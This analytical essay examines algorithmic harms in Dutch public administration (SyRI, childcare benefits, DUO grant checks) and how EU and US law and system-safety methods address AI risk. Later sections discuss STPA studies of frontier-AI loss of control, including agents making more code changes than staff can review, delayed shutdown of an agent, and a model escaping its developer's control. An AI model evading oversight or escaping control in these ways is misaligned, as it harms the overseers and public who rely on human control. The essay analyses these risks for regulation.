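The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for benefit and tax fraud. It received a specific legal basis in 2014. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how it worked. Agencies combined records from up to 17 categories, including tax, property and housing. A risk model gave points for certain indicators, and people who scored above a cut-off could become the subject of a "risk report", which marked them as worth investigating. The report could stay on a register for two years, and the law didn't require anyone to tell the people concerned.

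The court held that the legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud could justify interfering with privacy. But the state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore couldn't check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. No independent body reviewed each project as a whole beforehand, and the committee that advised on projects consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

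Six years after SyRI got its legal basis, the court found that safeguards were missing. No one had to prove a wrongful accusation, because organisations challenged the legislation itself. The court declared the claims of the two individual claimants inadmissible. Its reasoning resembles an analysis of a control structure, since it asked who received information about the system and whether they could act on it.

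An analyst studying the whole system could have asked the same questions before 2014, along with some about the model. For example, SyRI gave more points to less common indicators. An unusual living arrangement isn't necessarily suspicious, so the analyst would have wanted evidence that rarity pointed to fraud. The authorities had also used SyRI only in "problem" districts, so the analyst would have looked for the kind of feedback loop that can distort predictive policing.

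The judgment didn't prohibit risk profiling in general. DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, kept using its own risk algorithm for another three years.

### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and often checked their entitlement only years later. It followed an "all or nothing" rule, according to the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. Parents who couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the costs had to repay the whole year's allowance. Some families had received about €30,000 a year, and demands could go back five years, so a family with a small gap in each year's records could owe €150,000.

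An IT system introduced in 2011 used a self-learning model to choose which applications to examine, and citizenship was one of its indicators. There were many warnings about how the administration treated parents.

| Year | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Official advisers opposed passing the law without a hardship clause | Parliament adopted a very limited clause |
| 2009 | The government's lawyer advised assessing each family's circumstances | The tax administration kept its strict interpretation |
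| 2014 | Parliament learned that repayments were high | Only a few members pursued the matter |
| 2017 | The Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families | The government didn't actively offer them compensation |
| 2017 | The tax administration's chief legal adviser described serious problems in a memo | Parliament received the full memo in December 2020 |

Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax administration appealed, and the highest administrative court upheld the "all or nothing" rule until 23 October 2019. In July 2020 the data protection authority reported that the risk model had used nationality in a discriminatory way. The authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its handling of nationality data, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. The government resigned in January 2021. Between 2012 and 2019, officials had labelled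 some 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent, and in 94% of cases the label was unjustified.

The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) calls the failures serious and systemic but adds that rule of law mechanisms eventually worked. The second claim is generous, since the highest court had supported the rule for years.

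A test of the risk model could have revealed its use of nationality, but not the repayment rule, which would have ruined families even if officials had selected them at random. A system analysis would have looked for a constraint that kept each repayment demand in proportion to the amount in doubt. It would also have examined what happened to caseworkers' reports about the effects of the policy, which senior managers either didn't hear of or ignored.

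The analysis would have had to include the courts too. A right of appeal is a weak control if the highest court shares the agency's mistaken view of the law and hears each family's case separately. When the court changed its position in 2019, it explained that the large number of similar cases had made the consequences apparent. An annual report on repayments and bankruptcies might have revealed those consequences much earlier.

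### The student-grant checks

DUO paid higher grants to students who lived away from their parents. From 2012 it used an algorithm to help choose whose address to check. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) lists three criteria that raised a student's risk score: a vocational course, a young age, and a short distance to the parents' home. Five officials refined the selection, and outside firms then visited the students.

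The algorithm used by DUO, the Dutch education agency, did not include ethnic origin as a criterion, but it did include how far students lived from their parents. Students with a migration background usually live closer to their parents, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024). DataGuidance reports that the data protection authority found DUO had based its criteria on "experience and common sense" without an objective justification. DUO had also never evaluated the algorithm.

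Students could file an objection with DUO and then go to court. Nouws and Dobbe report that judges annulled most of the accusations. Each judgment helped one student, but the algorithm continued to select others in the same way. DutchNews.nl's *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023) reports that lawyers in two court cases, in 2021 and 2022, warned DUO about possible ethnic profiling.

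The pattern became public in June 2023, when journalists asked 32 lawyers about their clients. Of the lawyers' 376 cases, 97% involved students with ethnic minority roots, according to DutchNews.nl's *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation*. People who hire lawyers aren't a random sample, but such a high figure still needed explaining. The education minister stopped the algorithm and commissioned the accounting firm PwC to investigate. PwC concluded that the checks had indirectly discriminated against these students (DutchNews.nl, 2024).

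Courts could see only part of the problem. Officials visited almost 27,000 students at home between 2012 and 2023 and accused almost 10,000 of fraud. The other 17,000 or so were also inspected but had no accusation to appeal.

Even a court that decided every case correctly could have missed the discrimination. Suppose 5% of students in each of two groups misuse the grant, and the algorithm is no better than chance at finding them within either group. It sends inspectors to 20% of the first group and 4% of the second.

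| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Visits | 400 | 320 |
| Misuse found | 20 | 16 |
| Misuse found with 720 random visits | 7 | 29 |

All 36 accusations are true, so a judge who examined them one by one would uphold them all. But a student in the first group is five times as likely to get a visit, and an official who looks only at the results will think that the first group cheats more. Random visits would find as much misuse on average, so the unequal treatment has no benefit.

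A system analysis would therefore have called for DUO to compare its selections with a random sample, treat a run of annulled accusations as a reason to suspend the algorithm, and give somebody the authority to suspend it. *Challenging a ‘Hurt First, Fix Later’ Algorithmic System* (Qian, 2025) suggests that the law could also address such flaws through a duty of care in negligence that covers the design of welfare algorithms as well as their operation.

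To compare ethnic groups, DUO would have needed sensitive data about its students, but in the childcare case, keeping data on dual nationality was itself a violation. To avoid this, a national statistics office could link the records and give DUO only the totals.

The state has since accepted that the checks themselves wronged students, and in practice it now treats unjustified selection as a loss. It first set aside €61 million to repay fines and reclaimed grants to about 10,000 people, according to Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks*. Under a further scheme announced in 2026, some 12,000 students who had a home visit will get €500 each, and 10,000 who faced sanctions will get €2,000. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* explains that the state is liable for damage from the unjustified visits.

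### Fundamental rights in the AI Act

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ho-Dac, 2023) calls the reference to rights unprecedented in EU product legislation of this type. *The EU AI Act: Between Product Safety and Fundamental Rights*, by Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit, argues that the Act combines product safety law with rights protection and may deliver too little of both.

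The student-grant checks show how rights protection could fall short. A product assessment can establish that an algorithm scores students as its designers intended. It can't establish whether the distance to a student's parents is a lawful criterion, because that depends on the reasons for using it, which a laboratory can't test. Product safety could also suffer if assessors who know machinery well had to spend time on questions of equality law. Nobody can check Almada and Petit's prediction until the Act's high-risk duties apply.

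Harmonised standards may do little to protect fundamental rights. Ho-Dac, a volunteer on France's AI standards commission, reports that some people involved in standard-setting think rights are a matter for political institutions, while others want standards that build rights into the design of AI. Ho-Dac favours including rights, partly to make engineers more aware of them. A standard could require developers to compare error rates between groups, but a legislature or court would still have to decide which differences are lawful.

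The Act might not have covered DUO's algorithm. Its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, and officials may have set DUO's criteria by hand. A system analysis would have included the algorithm whether or not it counted as AI.

Article 27 comes closest to what Nouws and Dobbe propose, because it applies to the organisation that uses the system. Public bodies and companies that provide public services must carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use most listed high-risk systems. Banks and insurers must do the same for certain systems that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The organisation must describe how it will use the system, whom this is likely to affect, what harm could follow, who will oversee the system, and how people can complain. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the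 results. The duty is expected to start in December 2027.

DUO did no comparable assessment when it introduced its algorithm in 2012. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that data protection impact assessments were only introduced in May 2018. But an assessment might not have helped, because an official who believed the three criteria were neutral could have listed "students" as the people affected and seen no danger of discrimination. The assessment would be more useful if the law also required the agency to test its predictions after a year, for example by publishing how often inspectors had visited each group.

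### Rights as claims and risks as quantities

Some critics object to protecting rights through a risk-based approach. A right is a claim that others must respect, whereas a risk is a quantity that a company or agency can reduce until it considers the remainder acceptable. Suppose an agency checks 100,000 people and wrongly accuses 1% of them. It might call this an acceptable residual risk because the checks save money. But each of the 1,000 people wrongly accused still has a right to fair treatment, and the savings don't justify how they were treated.

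The contrast is less sharp in practice, because courts weigh many rights against other interests. In the SyRI case, The Hague District Court considered the cost of fraud, including €153 million in social security fraud, and asked whether the legislation struck a "fair balance". But the state still had to justify the legislation to an independent court, and some rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no balancing.

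The objection is therefore strongest where a provider's own judgement of acceptable risk replaces that justification, as it could under Article 9 of the AI Act. It is much weaker where a regulator uses risk only to decide which systems to inspect first.

System safety avoids part of the problem because its constraints are rules. A constraint such as "The agency must not stop a payment before the family has had a chance to respond" is almost the same as a procedural right. It protects every family and doesn't depend on a probability.

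The idea of control is harder to reconcile with rights. In a control diagram, the citizen is at the bottom, like the patient in the sepsis example, but people with rights must also be able to constrain the agency. Nouws and Dobbe therefore call for appeals and feedback mechanisms that citizens themselves can start. A family would have some control over the agency if filing an objection automatically suspended a repayment demand, but not if a complaints line only recorded their call.

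### Stretching the word "safety"

If discrimination and unfair procedures count as safety problems, almost anything bad might count as one. Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" in AI has undergone "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. "Bullying", for example, once referred to repeated aggression among children and now includes the shunning of adults at work. "Safety" in AI, on their account, has similarly expanded to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder ones, such as effects on emotional wellbeing.

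John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retain workers who had been laid off. If a statute simply required AI to be "safe" in this wide sense, inspectors would have to choose between values the legislature had never ranked. Companies could also present general improvements in their models as progress on safety.

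Fearnley and Habli don't decide whether the expansion is good or bad. One benefit they see is that developers may have to state exactly which harms a safety case covers. They draw on examples from research and policy, and compare safety engineers' usage with that of AI researchers and governments. Some of the "creep" may therefore be groups using the same word differently. Leveson's idea of a loss was also broader than the traditional one from the start.

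Nouws and Dobbe reply more directly that the method can serve other values, since the value an analyst chooses to protect "does not necessarily have to be safety". A law could require public bodies to look for places where arbitrary conduct is possible without calling the result safety. Engineers might then discover that the office hearing students' objections had no power to change the algorithm, while lawyers would decide whether the algorithm's criteria were justified.

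Their proposal still needs a proper trial. They discuss the student-grant checks briefly and with hindsight, so their discussion doesn't show that DUO would have found the flaw in 2012. They also accept that the method will be difficult to apply and that designers will face political choices. For example, fewer home visits would spare honest students the intrusion but let more misuse go unnoticed. An analysis can help an agency spread the burden of visits fairly, but parliament has to decide how many visits are worth making.

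## General-purpose models with no fixed context of use

The hazard analyses of the sepsis alert and the student-grant checks each started from a known use. A *general-purpose model* can be used for many tasks, most of which its developer can't foresee. The same model may draft a will, summarise a patient's records and write software for a power station. If safety depends on context, it is hard to see what safety checks the law could require before such a model is released.

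Dobbe concludes that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe as such. Others reply that some of the worst dangers arise inside the company that builds the model, so they don't depend on what customers do. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly acted on the second view.

### The curse of flexibility

Software has few of the physical limits, such as weight, heat and the strength of materials, that engineers face when they build with steel, so designers keep adding functions. When something goes wrong, they often add another layer of software instead of redesigning the system, because that is quicker and cheaper. System safety engineers call this the *curse of flexibility*. The main limit on software is how much of it people can understand, and the most serious problems arise when nobody knows what it should and shouldn't do.

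Dobbe regards generative AI as the extreme case, and argues roughly as follows:

1. A claim about safety only makes sense for a system in a particular context.
2. Engineers have to derive the safety requirements for a component, such as a model, from that context.
3. A general-purpose model has no particular context, and is too complex for anyone to understand fully.
4. The people who build the model are far removed from those who know the contexts in which others will use it.
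5. Developers can't rule out unsafe outputs by adding filters or further training afterwards.

Dobbe therefore considers "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, but gives the milder practical advice to use simpler models, or other solutions that engineers can analyse, for many safety-critical tasks.

### Testing the premises

Safety claims about a general-purpose model need a context, as do safety claims about steel. A steelmaker doesn't know whether a beam will end up in a bridge or a hospital, but engineers still build safe bridges. Similarly, a general-purpose model's lack of a fixed context doesn't prevent anyone from building a safe system with it.

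Unlike a model developer, a steelmaker can state the load at which a beam bends and expect the figure to hold in every bridge. A model's error rate on one task is a poor guide to its error rate on another, and an update can change both. Suppose 1,000 products use the same model equally often, and it makes errors in 2% of tasks in each. An update reduces the rate to 1% in 950 products but raises it to 10% in the other 50. The average falls to 1.45%, so the developer sees an improvement, even though the error rate in 50 products is five times what it was.

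Some requirements don't have to come from the context of use. Members of the public don't need help making a nerve agent in any context, so the developer can derive a constraint against giving that help from the loss alone. But there are few constraints of this kind, and even they can interfere with legitimate work such as vaccine research. Other requirements, such as a limit on false alarms, can't be set for all contexts at once.

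The premise about complexity is the strongest, because developers still understand little of how large models work internally. But a buyer can remove much of the flexibility. A hospital could use a general-purpose model only to copy drug names from doctors' letters into a form that accepts nothing outside a fixed list. A pharmacist would then check the form against the letter. The model would keep its other abilities, but the system would give it no way to use them, and an analyst could study the uses that remained. This solution doesn't work when the customer wants the flexibility, as with a chatbot that patients can ask about anything.

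The law can require developers to share information with people who know the context in which a model will be used. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build the models into their own systems documentation on matters such as intended uses, training methods and data. Providers who follow the EU's code of practice normally have 14 days to supply it (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A clinic whose staff only use a chatbot has no right to this documentation, because it isn't building a system.

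Dobbe is right that filters leave some unsafe outputs, and usefully concludes that whoever uses the model must either arrange the work so that an unsafe output can't lead to harm, or reconsider using the model. A law could require every organisation that uses a general-purpose model in safety-critical work to explain what happens when the model is wrong. The hospital could answer that the pharmacist checks each form, though it would need evidence that the checks catch errors. The law could also require the organisation to compare the model with a simpler one, but it shouldn't automatically require the simpler one, which might make more mistakes.

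### The developer as the system

Even before a model has any customers, it is part of a system made up of the developer's staff, computers and rules. An analyst can derive safety constraints for that system just as they would for a chemical plant.

| Hazard | Constraint on the developer | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can use a model that gives serious help with a weapon | Release the model only with safeguards that withstand expert attack | Results of expert tests; reports of misuse |
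| One person can copy the model's weights | Require several people to approve access | Access records; outside security reviews |
| AI agents make more changes than staff can check | Limit the changes to what staff can review | Number of changes; time spent on each review |

The first hazard doesn't depend on the context, even though a would-be attacker also needs materials and a laboratory. Leveson defines a hazard by what happens under worst-case conditions. A developer doesn't control laboratory suppliers, so it has to assume that some attackers will get what they need.

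This view fits the principle that designers are responsible for what they control, and it gives the law something definite to regulate. It doesn't refute Dobbe, because a developer could satisfy every constraint in the table and still sell a model that a hospital uses dangerously.

### STPA studies of frontier AI

Three recent papers apply STPA to *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable models.

| Study | Scope | What it added | Main limits |
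|---|---|---|---|
| *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) | An AI agent doing research inside an AI company | Human, organisational and technical causes of one kind of loss | One threat; a published scenario, not a real company |
| Barrett and colleagues (2025) | A single controller and the process it controls | A list of prompts for finding causes of loss of control | Covers only the operating phase; leaves out groups of agents and AI that improves itself |
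| Carlucci and colleagues (2026) | AI agents that write code inside a typical developer | Missing responsibilities, delays and gradual weakening of controls | Public documents only; no ranking of hazards |

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* found that developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert discussions but no systematic method of finding hazards. Its own analysis identified causes of loss that were not explicit in an earlier sketch of a safety case for the same scenario. The sketch was not meant to be complete, and the paper notes that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

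*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts that help an analyst examine each part of a control loop. It applies them to an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The framework assumes an AI system already exists and doesn't address whether anyone should build it. The paper leaves open whether the framework would work for AI far more capable than today's.

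*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful study for legislators. It draws the system's boundary around the developer and combines STPA with two related methods. One checks whether an organisation's published plans assign every task and source of feedback to someone. The other looks for ways ordinary variations in people's work can combine to create danger even when nothing has failed.

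The check of published plans found about 50 gaps or questions. For example, the documents named someone who could expand the use of a model inside the company, but nobody who could reduce it. They described security rules without identifying who kept them up to date. The developers may well have assigned these tasks internally, but an outsider can't tell whether they did.

STPA also identified the risk that a safety team correctly decides to stop an AI agent, but an approval procedure makes the decision take effect too late. Testing the model wouldn't reveal this risk, because the delay comes from the company's procedure.

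The third method showed that controls can weaken through a series of reasonable adjustments, much as Rasmussen described. Suppose a developer's staff can properly review 100 software changes a day. Its AI agents make 80 changes a day at first, and 240 a day after a year. Staff are still required to review every change, but they can now properly review at most 42% of them. A regulator that read only the rule would see no difference. Carlucci and colleagues therefore want developers to report figures such as the number of changes per reviewer. Developers would publish only summaries and give the details to an auditor in confidence, since some of the figures could help an attacker.

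Carlucci and colleagues conclude that tests of models alone would not have produced these findings, which is convincing because the findings concern the organisation. But Carlucci and colleagues ruled out older methods such as fault trees and FMEA in advance instead of trying them on the same case. An earlier comparison by Rismani and colleagues also didn't show that STPA finds more problems than FMEA. The evidence therefore supports adding some analysis of the developer to tests of its models, but it doesn't yet show that STPA is the best method for frontier AI.

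There is little evidence on how much effort STPA would take. *Systematic Hazard Analysis* relies on the Google pilot described earlier, and estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA within a few weeks. A developer could reuse much of one analysis in the next. Carlucci and colleagues saved labour by having language models suggest loss scenarios for people to review, but they warn that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider. If a developer used its own model for this, the analysis could miss scenarios that the model failed to suggest.

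### "Systemic risk" in the AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. Article 3(65) defines this as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that significantly affects the EU market. The effect can come from a model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through the companies and people who use the model.

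"High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A provider can contest the classification, and the European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

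Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the concept of systemic risk turns uncertainty about AI into a legal category without resolving it. The threshold identifies large models but not the harm they might do. A smaller model could be dangerous in critical infrastructure, while a larger one might pose no systemic risk. The legislature also gives companies a large role in deciding what counts as systemic risk, although they have an interest in the answer. Carey expects companies to concentrate on risks they can measure.

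Because the definition compares models with one another, a model could also stop counting as having high-impact capabilities when competitors overtook it, even though it could do as much harm as before. A fixed list of dangerous capabilities would avoid this problem, but the legislature would have to keep adding to it.

In some criticisms, Carey asks too much of the law. Nobody knows all the dangers of these models, and a more precise definition could give companies certainty about the wrong things. Carey gives the example of EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which were meant to save smaller fish. Scientists later questioned whether it was wise to catch the larger ones, which were more likely to produce large offspring. Carey accepts that general-purpose AI needs regulation.

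The criticism of the boundary between models and systems is harder to answer. Carey points out that a model causes harm only as part of a system, yet a company that builds a system on a model with systemic risk may have few duties of its own. It could run a popular advice service and face little more than transparency rules, unless the use was on the high-risk list. Giving every such company the model developer's duties would overwhelm small firms. It would be more reasonable to require the company to report dangerous behaviour to the developer, and the developer to act on the reports.

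### The Safety and Security chapter

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply with these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Act's timetable lets the Commission enforce them from 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

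The chapter addresses part of Carey's criticism, which was based on earlier drafts. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. For each risk, they set measurable risk levels and decide in advance which are acceptable. They may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if its risks are acceptable with a margin of safety.

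Much of the chapter concerns the developer's organisation. One way to comply is to have a board committee oversee systemic risk and make a senior executive responsible for monitoring it. That executive must not also run research or product development. Developers must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. One suggested sign of a healthy risk culture is that staff say in an anonymous survey that they feel comfortable raising concerns. These measures resemble a safety control structure because they combine responsibility with resources and feedback.

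Developers also have to give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. They must update the report if use of the model changes materially or if a near miss undermines the explanation. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are weak on both points.

From a system-safety point of view, the European Commission's Code has four weaknesses:

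- **Self-assessment.** The developer sets its own risk levels and judges whether it has met them. The AI Office doesn't have to approve a model before release, and can allow the full report to arrive up to 15 business days late.
- **A technical idea of context.** Signatories accept that they should consider the foreseeable software around a model and the computing power available to it. The same passage doesn't mention staffing, training or working rules in the organisations that use the model.
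- **Use before release.** The full assessment is due at the latest before a model goes on the market. Until then, a developer could use the model internally for months with only lighter tests, unless these or an incident led it to do more.
- **Narrow incident reports.** The developer must describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs and any failed safeguards. It doesn't have to ask why reviewers were too busy to notice the problem, although a good investigator would.

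The number of companies the chapter will cover is also uncertain. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the independent experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Without either change, the office would receive far more reports than it could properly examine.

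### California, New York and Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, and they break the law if they don't follow it. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks from using models inside the company.

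SB 53 is more specific than the AI Act about which losses count. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. This definition is easier to apply than the AI Act's "systemic risk", but it leaves out a lot. If a model led 1,000 hospitals to make one fatal mistake each, the 1,000 deaths might not count, because they didn't happen in a single incident.

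The California law goes further on internal use than the EU's Code. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Carlucci and colleagues examined the public record but couldn't find who was responsible for writing these summaries. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects certain employees who report dangers.

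New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The ban would have given courts a standard independent of the developer's framework, but courts would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable.

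A company can largely prepare for the European and Californian rules together. METR (2025) has written a template for a safety framework that draws on both. Using the template saves work, but a weakness in it could appear in several companies' frameworks.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. By 4 December 2026 its members had proposed three major bills, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the publication Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make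 developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

| Law or proposal | What it mainly regulates | Use inside the developer | Dangers that depend on the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code | The model and the developer's organisation | Lighter tests, then a full assessment before release | Other parts of the Act, if the use is high-risk |
| SB 53 | The developer's published framework | Regular summaries to the state | Mostly outside the law |
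| RAISE Act | The developer's published framework | Part of the framework | Mostly outside the law |
| MONITOR Act | Release of the model | Release approval would come too late for earlier use | Approval can't foresee every use |
| SAFE AI Act | The model and the developer | Government evaluators could observe it | Liability after some kinds of harm |

Evaluators inside a company could see whether staff had time to review the work of AI agents, which a test before release would not show. But the evaluators might come to depend on the company for information and explanations, as the FAA did with Boeing, so the regulator would have to employ them and rotate them between companies.

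None of these laws or proposals would much help the 50 companies whose products got worse after the update. The AI Act requires the developer to keep its documentation up to date, but the developer may not know that anything has gone wrong. A simple additional rule would require the developer to announce each significant update and keep the old version available for, say, three months, unless the old version had a dangerous fault. Each of the 1,000 companies could then test the new version in its own product, and the developer wouldn't need to know what all the products were.
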